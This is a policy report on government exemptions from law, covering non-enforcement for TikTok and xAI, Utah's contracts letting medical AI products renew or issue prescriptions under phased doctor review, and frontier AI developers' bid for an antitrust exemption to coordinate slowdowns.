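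The US Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that this clause lets the president forbid an official to carry out a statute. The justices reasoned that this would give the president a dispensing power that the Constitution nowhere supports.

No government can pursue every violation, however, and courts leave most of these choices to agencies for reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). That decision is why non-enforcement is so hard to challenge. Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions, and the agency refused. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that courts are poorly placed to second-guess an agency's judgements about whether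 a violation has occurred, whether a case would succeed, and whether the agency's money would do more good elsewhere. He added that an agency that declines to act usually isn't using coercive power against anyone.

Rehnquist left room for exceptions. Congress can limit an agency's discretion by telling it when to enforce. The Court also left open whether courts can review an agency that refuses to act only because it wrongly believes it has no jurisdiction, or one that adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its statutory duties.

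When an official sets enforcement priorities, people who break the law still risk punishment. The police may ignore drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, but they don't promise those drivers that they can speed next month. An official who dispenses with a law tells a particular person in advance that it will not apply. Officials may put one case behind another because they are short of staff or the evidence is weak, but if they disagree with what Congress decided, they should ask Congress to change the law.

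The TikTok case counts as dispensing under both tests. Bondi named the companies, promised them immunity for conduct that was still going on, and relied on the president's view of national security, a question Congress had already decided. A shortage of resources played no part. The administration's best defence is that it was negotiating the sale Congress wanted, and that a shutdown would have cut off 170 million users. That might justify a short pause, but Congress had foreseen the problem and allowed 90 days on stated conditions. The president took four times as long without meeting them.

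The turbines are harder to classify. An official who concludes that a rule doesn't cover a machine is interpreting the law, which officials must do routinely. If the Memphis and Mississippi regulators sincerely believed that trailer-mounted turbines were exempt, they made a legal error rather than claiming a power to excuse xAI. Their error resembles the mistaken belief about jurisdiction that the Court declined to rule on in *Heckler*, although *Heckler* concerns federal agencies and these were county and state ones. The regulators' belief became much harder to defend in January 2026, once EPA had put the correct reading in writing.

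The Justice Department's motion was closer to dispensing, because the department was trying to stop a court from applying a statute to one company, not just declining to act against xAI itself. It cited *Heckler* for the principle that courts should not review its reasons, but the prisoners in *Heckler* were trying to make an agency act, while the NAACP was asking nothing of EPA. The NAACP's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's xAI* (2026) describes the motion as a claim that xAI may break the law "solely because the Trump administration says so". That summary is partisan, but the department did argue that its objection was enough and that its reasons did not matter.

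### Why outsiders rarely win

A company that benefits from non-enforcement may never have to apply for it. Without an application, neighbours and competitors have no docket on which to object, and officials don't have to publish reasons that a court could test. In Memphis, SELC had to hire aircraft to find out how many turbines xAI was running. Tan had to sue to read the TikTok letters.

Officials may also decline to enforce a rule without attaching conditions. Mississippi's regulator received updates from xAI's consultants as the plant grew from three turbines to 27, but it did not use the state's permit process to cap the turbines' emissions. The regulator read the 12-month limit as the only real restriction, and xAI could add turbines without asking for a new decision. If a regulator also sets no end date, outsiders have no renewal at which to argue their case.

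Even people who find out in time may have nobody to sue. Only the Attorney General can enforce the TikTok statute, so a rival app that lost viewers to TikTok could not sue Apple or Google for carrying it. The rival could have sued the Attorney General, but would have had to overcome *Heckler* and show that a court order would repair its loss.

The Clean Air Act let the NAACP avoid that obstacle by suing xAI directly, without challenging anyone's decision not to enforce. Even so, the data centre had the electricity it needed for more than a year before a judge ruled on the exemption. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, warns that if the Justice Department's argument succeeds, the government will have a powerful way to dismiss environmental citizen suits it dislikes. Brown has rejected the argument, but a higher court could still accept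 it.

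## Utah's waivers for named medical AI products

Unlike Mississippi with xAI's turbines, Utah makes an AI company sign a contract that lists the rules it is exempt from, the conditions it must meet and the date the exemption ends. By October 2026 at least seven companies had signed one, all for health products. Doctronic's contract is the most controversial because it lets a chatbot renew prescriptions, and could eventually let it do so before a doctor reviews them.

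### How a company gets an agreement

Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce. Any company that uses AI in Utah, or wants to, may ask the office for a regulatory mitigation agreement. The applicant must show that it has the expertise and money to run a test, a plan for monitoring the risks, and a product whose benefits to consumers "may outweigh" the risks of relaxed enforcement. That is a lower standard than the one for Zoox's robotaxi, which NHTSA had to find at least as safe overall as a compliant vehicle.

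The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot grant relief alone. The head of the agency that enforces the relevant rule must also sign, and for medical products that is usually the director of the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors and pharmacists. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement covers one named company, one product and one set of tasks. A rival with identical software needs its own agreement but is free to apply for one, so the companies with agreements are not a closed class.

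The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps for applying. The company first submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages, then one of 20 to 50 pages or more, which outside clinicians and technical experts review. It also supplies a demonstration or a test version so that officials can try to make the product fail. The office sometimes approaches companies first, which helps it find products it wants to study but gives an advantage to companies that officials already know.

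An agreement initially lasts up to 12 months. The original act allowed one 12-month extension. From 6 May 2026, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) allows two, so relief can now last up to three years. According to the Better Utah Institute, the House passed the bill by 69 votes to 0 and the Senate by 28 to 0. The bill also made limits on the number and location of users optional and repealed the office's duty to work with participants on benchmarks.

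The office must audit participants regularly and can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. The act expires on 1 July 2027 unless legislators renew it, according to a later update to BABL AI's *Utah Governor Signs Bill Establishing a Model AI Governance Framework* (2024).

### What Doctronic's agreement allows

Doctronic's terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. A patient who needs a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of the drugs patients have collected. It then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews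 the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The software may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

Schedule A of the agreement sets out the relief in five clauses. The first lets the software authorise renewals for Utah residents. In the second, the licensing division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice.

The third clause covers telehealth, or remote care. Utah normally forbids telehealth providers to prescribe for a patient they have no existing relationship with if they rely only on an online questionnaire or the patient's own account of their history. The division treats Doctronic as complying with that rule if its software follows the agreed steps. The company is also exempt from the requirement that human telehealth providers keep medical records and make them available to patients.

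Under the fourth clause, the division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the software handles, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. But the office says in its public FAQ that the licensing standards for the professionals named in its agreements are "untouched". A doctor who signs a prescription without reading it would normally risk their licence, so the waiver removes one of the main reasons for a named prescriber to be careful.

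The last clause limits all this relief to prescription renewals. The ordinary rules still apply to Doctronic's other services, such as its general health chatbot and its $39 video visits with doctors.

#### Remedies, drugs and reports

Only the licensing division gave up powers. An injured patient can still sue Doctronic, other state bodies can still act against it, and federal law applies in full. If someone sues the state over the pilot, Doctronic has to cover the cost. Because the division signed a contract, Doctronic has firmer protection against its regulator while the agreement lasts than Upstart had under its first letter.

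Doctronic may renew prescriptions only for drugs on an agreed list, or formulary. The original list had about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, asthma, diabetes and depression. The state excluded controlled substances such as opioids, injections and short courses of antibiotics, but the list included blood thinners, steroids, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat but can also cause a dangerous one.

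Every month, Doctronic must report how many renewals its software approved and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, what patients complained about, and any harm it knows of. It must also supply a random sample of cases with the patients' details removed. Before patients use the service, Doctronic must tell them that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. The company may not sell their data or use it for advertising.

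Either side can end the agreement at any time, which immediately ends Doctronic's protection. Doctronic may not mention the agreement in its advertising without written approval, a sensible precaution given the CFPB's trouble with Payactiv. But the state weakened its own disclaimer of endorsement by announcing the pilot in a Utah Department of Commerce news release titled *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

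### Human review in three phases

Doctronic must earn looser oversight of its prescription renewals over three phases. In the first phase, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards. In the third, doctors review a monthly sample. Later agreements follow the same pattern with different numbers, as the table shows.

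| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing common drugs | Renewing psychiatric drugs | Starting acne treatment |
| Checks before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients (original terms) | First 250 requests | Every prescription at first, by two doctors |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the original terms | More than 98% | At least 95%, with no missed safety stop |
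| Full review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Later sampling | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of the two renewal pilots, Legion can advance past the first 250 requests only if doctors disagree with its software no more than four times, and past the next 1,000 only if they disagree no more than nine times.

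The office later tightened the first phase of Doctronic's pilot. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 cases, but now each group of drugs must reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance. The office must still approve each move.

The change matters because a small sample may contain hardly any of the riskier drugs. Suppose blood thinners make up 4% of renewals and the software makes a serious mistake in one of every 100 blood-thinner cases. The first 250 renewals would include about ten for blood thinners, and there would be a 90% chance that none of the ten contained a mistake. If doctors instead check 250 blood-thinner renewals, the chance of seeing no mistake falls to about 8%. The original formulary has at least nine drug classes. If the office groups drugs by those classes, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can advance.

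Agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure of safety. A doctor who sees the software's recommendation first may accept it too readily, and Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not require the reviewing doctors to be independent of the company. A 98% agreement rate also counts a trivial difference of opinion the same as a potentially fatal error, so the state has Doctronic rate the risk in each disagreement as well.

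### When the pilot started

Sources give at least three start dates for Doctronic's pilot, which don't conflict because they refer to different events. The parties signed the 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, and its term began then. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that the service went live in December. The state announced it on 6 January 2026, and many later accounts date the launch to January.

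The gap shortened the state's experiment, since at least a month of the contract passed before any patient could use the service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy corrected this in its contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), under which the 12 months start only when Nolla makes its product available and notifies the office.

### The medical board's objection

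Utah's Medical Licensing Board advises the licensing division on doctors. Its head said he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news, according to Perrone's Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. They warned that drugs that are safe when first prescribed can later cause side effects or interact with new medicines. Perrone dates the letter to March, but the state's reply and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* give 20 April. The office's director, Zach Boyd, spoke to the board in March, which may explain the different date.

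The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and the division's director, Mark Steinagel, pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before it began and that the office could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board's members that its role is advisory, and complained that the members had sidestepped the purpose of the state's open-meetings law by writing a joint letter outside a public meeting.

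The doctors' checks were a good reason not to suspend the pilot that week, but they did not address the board's main worry about what would happen once the checks ended. Because a doctor still approves every renewal, patients are not yet relying on the software alone, and the most contentious part of the waiver has hardly been used. The state had also made the process harder for the board to trust by letting board members learn about the pilot from reporters.

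The board did not get the suspension it sought, but it gained influence. It set up an AI working group that now meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals before approval. Officials asked for the board's help with about 40 new pilot proposals, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the office prepared for the board. The slides also list changes to Doctronic's pilot, including outside checks of the company's data. The office removed flecainide from the formulary, as well as butalbital, a potentially habit-forming sedative in some headache pills.

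### The memorandum on health records

Critics had also objected that Doctronic's software did not need access to a patient's medical record. A record of the drugs a patient has collected shows, for instance, that they have been taking metformin for diabetes, but not that a recent blood test found failing kidneys, which can make the drug unsafe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers the problem.

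The office weighed three options. It could require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or provide a free telehealth appointment before renewing any prescription. It could have Doctronic recommend one of these steps but let patients decline, with their reasons recorded. Or it could leave the terms alone. The office chose the second option because a strict requirement might exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate. It also argued that human prescribers often work without full records. Utah pharmacists, for example, can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber.

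The office acknowledged that the comparison is weak because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, whereas a chatbot can do neither. It also conceded that past records matter most in long-term illness, the subject of Doctronic's pilot.

Two of its other arguments are less convincing. It reasoned that records matter less because the formulary leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but in the same memorandum it recommended requiring recent test results for patients on certain blood thinners and on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. It also counted the doctors' checks in the first phase as a safeguard, although the pilot is designed to phase them out.

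The most useful finding was that Doctronic's terms of service conflicted with the state's October promise that patients would keep their right to sue. Under the terms, the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and damages were limited to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. These provisions could have discouraged an injured patient from suing, though courts might not have enforced them. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for claims over renewals.

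Nolla's agreement forbids such disclaimers from the start and requires the company to submit its terms to the office before launch. However, its clause on remedies is narrower than Doctronic's. It preserves claims by people who suffer physical harm, under laws the agreement does not waive. It doesn't abolish other claims, but unlike Doctronic's clause, it doesn't guarantee that they survive.

### What the state cannot waive

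Federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed to prescribe them, which helps explain why Utah requires a doctor's name on every renewal. In later phases, however, the doctor may have approved only the software's general instructions and never seen the individual case. No court appears to have decided whether that satisfies the federal requirement.

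The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. It apparently has not said publicly whether it considers Doctronic's renewal software a medical device. The Utah office says its pilots concern only state rules on professional practice and do not affect the FDA's powers. A 2016 federal law excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, but only if the professionals can check the basis for its advice and do not rely mainly on it. Doctronic will have a weaker claim to that exclusion once its software sends renewals to pharmacies before a doctor reads them.

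### What anyone has measured

The best-known performance figures come from Doctronic. Before the pilot, researchers including its chief executive, Matt Pavelle, compared the company's software with doctors in 500 urgent-care telehealth cases. The software's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts reviewed cases in which the diagnoses differed and judged the software better in 36.1% of them. The researchers found no case in which the software had made up clinical information.

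Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that its AI matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of how well the AI handles renewals. An urgent-care doctor often treats a new and fairly simple complaint, and two different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment. Renewing a prescription depends on noticing whether something has changed in a patient who has taken the same drug for years.

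Evidence from the pilot is more limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave an update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It had received two monthly reports and knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its software's disagreements with doctors as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The update doesn't include the number of renewals or the rate at which doctors agreed with the software.

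The office later told the medical board that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and that the software tended to be overcautious. That is encouraging, but the slides contain no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how often the doctors agreed or how many cases they checked. The pilot was still in its first phase when Perrone reported on it in July.

TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that a March 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum praised the pilot's safeguards but criticised the limited evidence behind it and called for independent evaluation. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) later reported the arrival of outside evaluators in October. The office now also expects participants to publish their disagreement rates every quarter, next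 to the rate at which doctors disagree with each other.

### From a wellness app to new prescriptions

Utah's agreements have moved from tolerating occasional mistakes to letting software treat patients.

| Company | Date | What the agreement permits |
|---|---|---|
| ElizaChat | December 2024 | A wellness app for teenagers, with 30 days to correct any drift into therapy |
| Dentacor | May 2025 | AI help in diagnosing certain dental conditions |
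| Doctronic | October 2025 | Renewing about 190 common drugs |
| Legion Health | 2026 | Renewing certain psychiatric drugs |
| August AI | Announced October 2026 | Renewing prescriptions |
| Nolla Health | Announced October 2026 | Diagnosing mild acne and issuing the first prescription |
| Expect Fitness | Announced October 2026 | Assessing patients and planning physical therapy |

ElizaChat makes an app that schools can offer to students. The company did not ask to provide therapy, which requires a licence. Utah gave it 30 days to fix the problem if the app strayed into a conversation that only a therapist may lead (TechBuzz News, 2024). In return, the company had to refer severe cases to a trusted adult, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

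The agreement with Dentacor brought AI into diagnosis, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Government Technology dates the agreement to May. Doctronic's agreement went further by letting software authorise treatment that a clinician had already chosen.

Legion's agreement was narrower than Doctronic's. It gave Legion no new kind of permission, because Doctronic's list already included common antidepressants such as sertraline. Legion may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), and its software must hand a patient to a human at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. August AI's permission is also for renewals, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

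The state took the larger legal step on 5 October 2026, when it announced Nolla's pilot. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Nolla's software can examine an adult with acne, decide how severe it is and choose a cream or gel. It must turn away anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. If a serious failure occurs, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors approve every prescription.

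Expect Fitness received permission to assess patients and give them exercises on a digital platform. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot covers care plans for pelvic floor therapy, which strengthens muscles that childbirth can weaken. Expect Fitness's software, like Nolla's, does more than continue a treatment that a clinician chose. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the wider effort.

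In this case, starting a treatment may be less risky than renewing one, although it sounds riskier. The wrong acne cream will usually do no worse than irritate the skin, whereas a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause fatal bleeding. The state's choice of acne was therefore cautious. A later applicant can still cite Nolla as proof that Utah lets software write first prescriptions, and may propose a condition in which mistakes do more damage.

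Utah's sequence of approvals has some features of an exemption cascade. The office used the same case counts, 250 and 1,000, for Legion as for Doctronic, so its earlier work probably made the second prescribing agreement easier to write. The roughly 40 proposals suggest that visible approvals attracted applicants, although rapid improvement in AI would have attracted some anyway. Utah has also tended to add conditions to later agreements, but it approved Nolla's pilot before publishing full results from Doctronic's. Experience therefore seems to have improved the contracts more than it slowed the approvals.

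### After Doctronic's first year

Doctronic's original term ended in October 2026. The company had to request an extension at least 30 days earlier, and the office had to decide before the term expired. The office does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. In late November its website still listed the term as October 2025 to October 2026, with any continuation requiring a decision. If the office did not grant an extension, the division's promise not to enforce its rules has lapsed. A second extension might require amending Doctronic's contract, which, unlike the current statute, allows only one.

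Utah has not changed its general prescribing rules. In the slides for the medical board, the office suggested four long-term models. AI might be supervised by a doctor, given a kind of licence after a "digital residency", required to succeed in trials, or monitored for as long as it is in use. Any of these could replace separate contracts with a standard that every company could try to meet, but so far they are only ideas for discussion.

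Utah already has a general law for mental health chatbots. The legislature passed it in 2025, a few months after the ElizaChat agreement, and it sets rules on disclosure and the use of personal information. The office supported the bill and says the law gave companies a clear path into the market. ElizaChat's application may have helped officials see what such a law should cover, but the app had operated under its agreement too briefly to supply much evidence.

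Other states have created similar programmes, though none appears to have copied the Doctronic agreement. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that Arizona and Texas have AI sandboxes and that Wyoming is developing one, while Hooper Lundy adds Delaware and mentions a proposed federal waiver programme. Texas passed its law in June 2025, four months before Utah signed with Doctronic, so if Texas was following Utah, its model was the 2024 statute rather than the prescription experiment.

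## The antitrust exemption sought by frontier AI developers

Each of Utah's agreements relaxes a few state rules for one company. In 2026, leading AI developers wanted relief from a federal law that applies to almost every American business, the antitrust ban on agreements between competitors that restrain trade. They believed they might need to work together to slow the development of dangerous models, and feared that the law would punish them for agreeing to do so. An exemption would mainly favour a small group, because only a few companies train the most capable models. But a bill that two senators introduced in July would let any two companies use the exemption, regardless of when they were founded.

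### Why rivals may not agree to slow down

A company may delay its own model for as long as it likes, because the main ban in the Sherman Act of 1890 applies only to agreements with others. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against any benefit to competition, a test they call the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without considering the companies' reasons. These include price-fixing and, normally, agreements between rivals to restrict output, because customers end up paying higher prices for less output.

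*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause could fall into that category because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release a product. The government could prosecute the companies, and customers who proved a loss could sue for three times the amount. If a slowdown left ten million subscribers with a chatbot worth $1 a month less than it would otherwise have been, they would lose $120 million over a year, and the companies could owe them $360 million.

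The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead applies the law to a proposal by two researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but high if they sign a contract to stop. An arrangement in which each company hires the same auditor to decide when it must stop is easier to defend than a contract, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause more reliable, but they also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

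Courts have reason to be wary of rivals who say they are cooperating for the public good. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce smog. The carmakers had shared their patents and presented the work as a joint effort against pollution, but the government alleged that they had used the arrangement to delay the equipment. The defendants settled the case the same year.

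### Safety as a defence

AI developers would say they were slowing down to protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, making buildings and bridges less safe.

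Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the Court that judges applying the rule of reason may ask only how an agreement affects competition. Congress had already decided that competition is good for buyers, so an industry cannot defend itself by arguing that competition in its field is too dangerous. He pointed out that badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also do serious harm, so an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the act. But he added that an industry with special characteristics may ask Congress for an exemption. AI developers who think that racing is dangerous therefore have a weak defence in court, but Congress is the right place to make their case.

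Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not customers. That distinction may not persuade a judge, since a bridge collapse can also kill people who did not hire the engineer.

Companies may still agree on some safety standards. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted that private standards can help buyers if they rest on impartial expert judgement. But it let a verdict stand against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had recruited voters to pack a meeting and keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. AI developers could probably lawfully agree on how to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, if each company decides for itself what to do about the result. An agreement that nobody will release a new model before a certain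 date is much closer to the engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which the Court struck down in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

### The defence bill and the published texts

Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, so legislators often try to attach other measures to it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the 2026 bill earlier in the year. The provision does not appear to have become law by early December, and it is unclear whether the final bill includes it.

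Two related texts show what such an exemption could look like, though the wording in the Senate's defence bill may have differed. On 18 June, Republican Representative Bob Latta offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), apparently as an addition to the House defence bill. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) as a separate bill. The House version had nine co-sponsors, five of them Republicans, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

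Both texts let organisations exchange information and help each other in good faith to reduce certain AI security risks. These risks include the theft of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of the others. The texts differ on delaying a model.

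| | Latta amendment (June 2026) | Schiff–Banks bill (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may do about delays | Exchange information or assistance to coordinate strategies | Coordinate or enter into agreements |
| Who must receive notice first | The Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
| Who must prove good faith and an exclusive safety purpose | The companies | The companies |
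| When the exemption will not stop the government from seeking a court order | If either agency finds bad faith or unreasonably anticompetitive acts | If the companies cannot prove their defence, or the Attorney General shows that their conduct would probably increase AI security risks overall |

The July bill gives the companies more protection. It clearly covers an agreement to delay, and if the companies prove their purpose, the government can no longer stop them solely because the delay harms competition too much.

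Neither text requires the government to approve a delay or sets a waiting period before it can begin. The companies' notices would be secret, so customers and excluded competitors might not learn that an agreement existed. Both texts say that the protection for exchanging information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market or boycotts. They don't repeat this for delays, although the companies would still have to prove that safety was their only purpose.

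That requirement may be stricter than it looks. The texts allow no more than an "insubstantial part" of the conduct to serve another purpose. Training a frontier model is very expensive, so a company that postpones it saves money for a while. A plaintiff would point to those savings, and the company would have to prove that they hardly mattered to its decision. Lawyers might therefore advise against a long delay even if Congress passed the bill.

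### What the companies asked for and how opponents described it

In 2023, Anthropic asked only for guidance from regulators on which kinds of safety coordination existing law allows. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay on 12 September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not to stop training them.

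The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly joined him in supporting a slower pace the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opposed the idea two days earlier. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies also approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That exemption would go further than the narrow provision in the Senate's defence bill.

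Opponents described the request as a bid for market power. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reproduces a Politico report of a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 15 September. Ted Cruz accused AI executives of wanting to "lock in our monopoly status", and Josh Hawley, a fellow Republican senator, said he would never consent to letting three or four of the world's most powerful companies collude. Their opposition matters because the Schiff–Banks bill went to the same committee (PolicySoup, *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

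FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that the companies were sincere. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned why they were asking for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. The two requests are compatible, since an agreement could start before Congress had written any rules. But Ferguson had a point about control, because an exemption would let the companies, rather than officials, decide how fast is too fast.

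Some critics on the left reached a similar conclusion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic. Amodei wanted evaluators from outside groups to work inside each company, as some bank supervisors do. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on the company for access, and may hope to work there later, are less independent. Neither published text would require even this much outside checking before a company relied on the exemption.

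### The September lawsuit

On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, AP reported an antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (which AP calls SpaceXAI). The plaintiffs say the four companies had already agreed to slow AI development and that this could harm their paying customers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). No ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

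The plaintiffs need evidence that the companies made an agreement, and the public statements of 12 September are evidence only that their leaders shared a view. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a case against telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories, because each might have done so for its own reasons. Companies may also lobby the government together, even for rules that would hurt their competitors, under a doctrine that dates from a 1961 case about railways. Amodei's essay helps the defence in one respect, because it presents coordination between companies as a future step that needs government support. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if they found private messages in which the companies agreed on dates or limits.

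Still, the lawsuit shows that the companies faced a real legal risk. A discussion of slowing down led to a claim in little more than a week, and a promise from federal officials not to sue would not have prevented it.

### A safety agreement or a truce between incumbents

Supporters of an exemption argue that competition pushes developers to release models sooner than they would like, and that no company can solve this problem alone. For example, two developers might each prefer to spend three more months testing their next models. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so both release early, though both would have preferred an enforceable agreement that made them wait. Felstead notes that a 2023 open letter asked every AI company to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused, since none could trust the others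 to do the same.

A safety agreement between AI developers has the same structure as a price cartel. Two bakeries could both earn more by baking less bread, but each is tempted to bake extra while the other holds back. Antitrust law does not enforce an agreement to bake less, so that the temptation will break it. A judge who looks only at the companies' incentives can't tell a safety agreement from a cartel, and has to ask whether the danger is real and whether the delay is longer than the danger requires.

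Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the strongest case for the bill, though its authors helped develop the proposal and advised the sponsors. Its best example is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese developers have used hidden accounts to do this to American models. Each American company sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so they would find more by sharing information. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation at all. A company acting alone also achieves very little by limiting a powerful new model to trusted partners if a rival releases an equally capable one to everybody.

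This is a good reason to protect the exchange of information, which need not make any product scarcer, but a weaker reason to protect agreements to delay, which reduce what customers can buy. The bill would put both in the same exemption. Congress could instead pass only the information-sharing part, or require official approval for delays but not for warnings about suspicious accounts.

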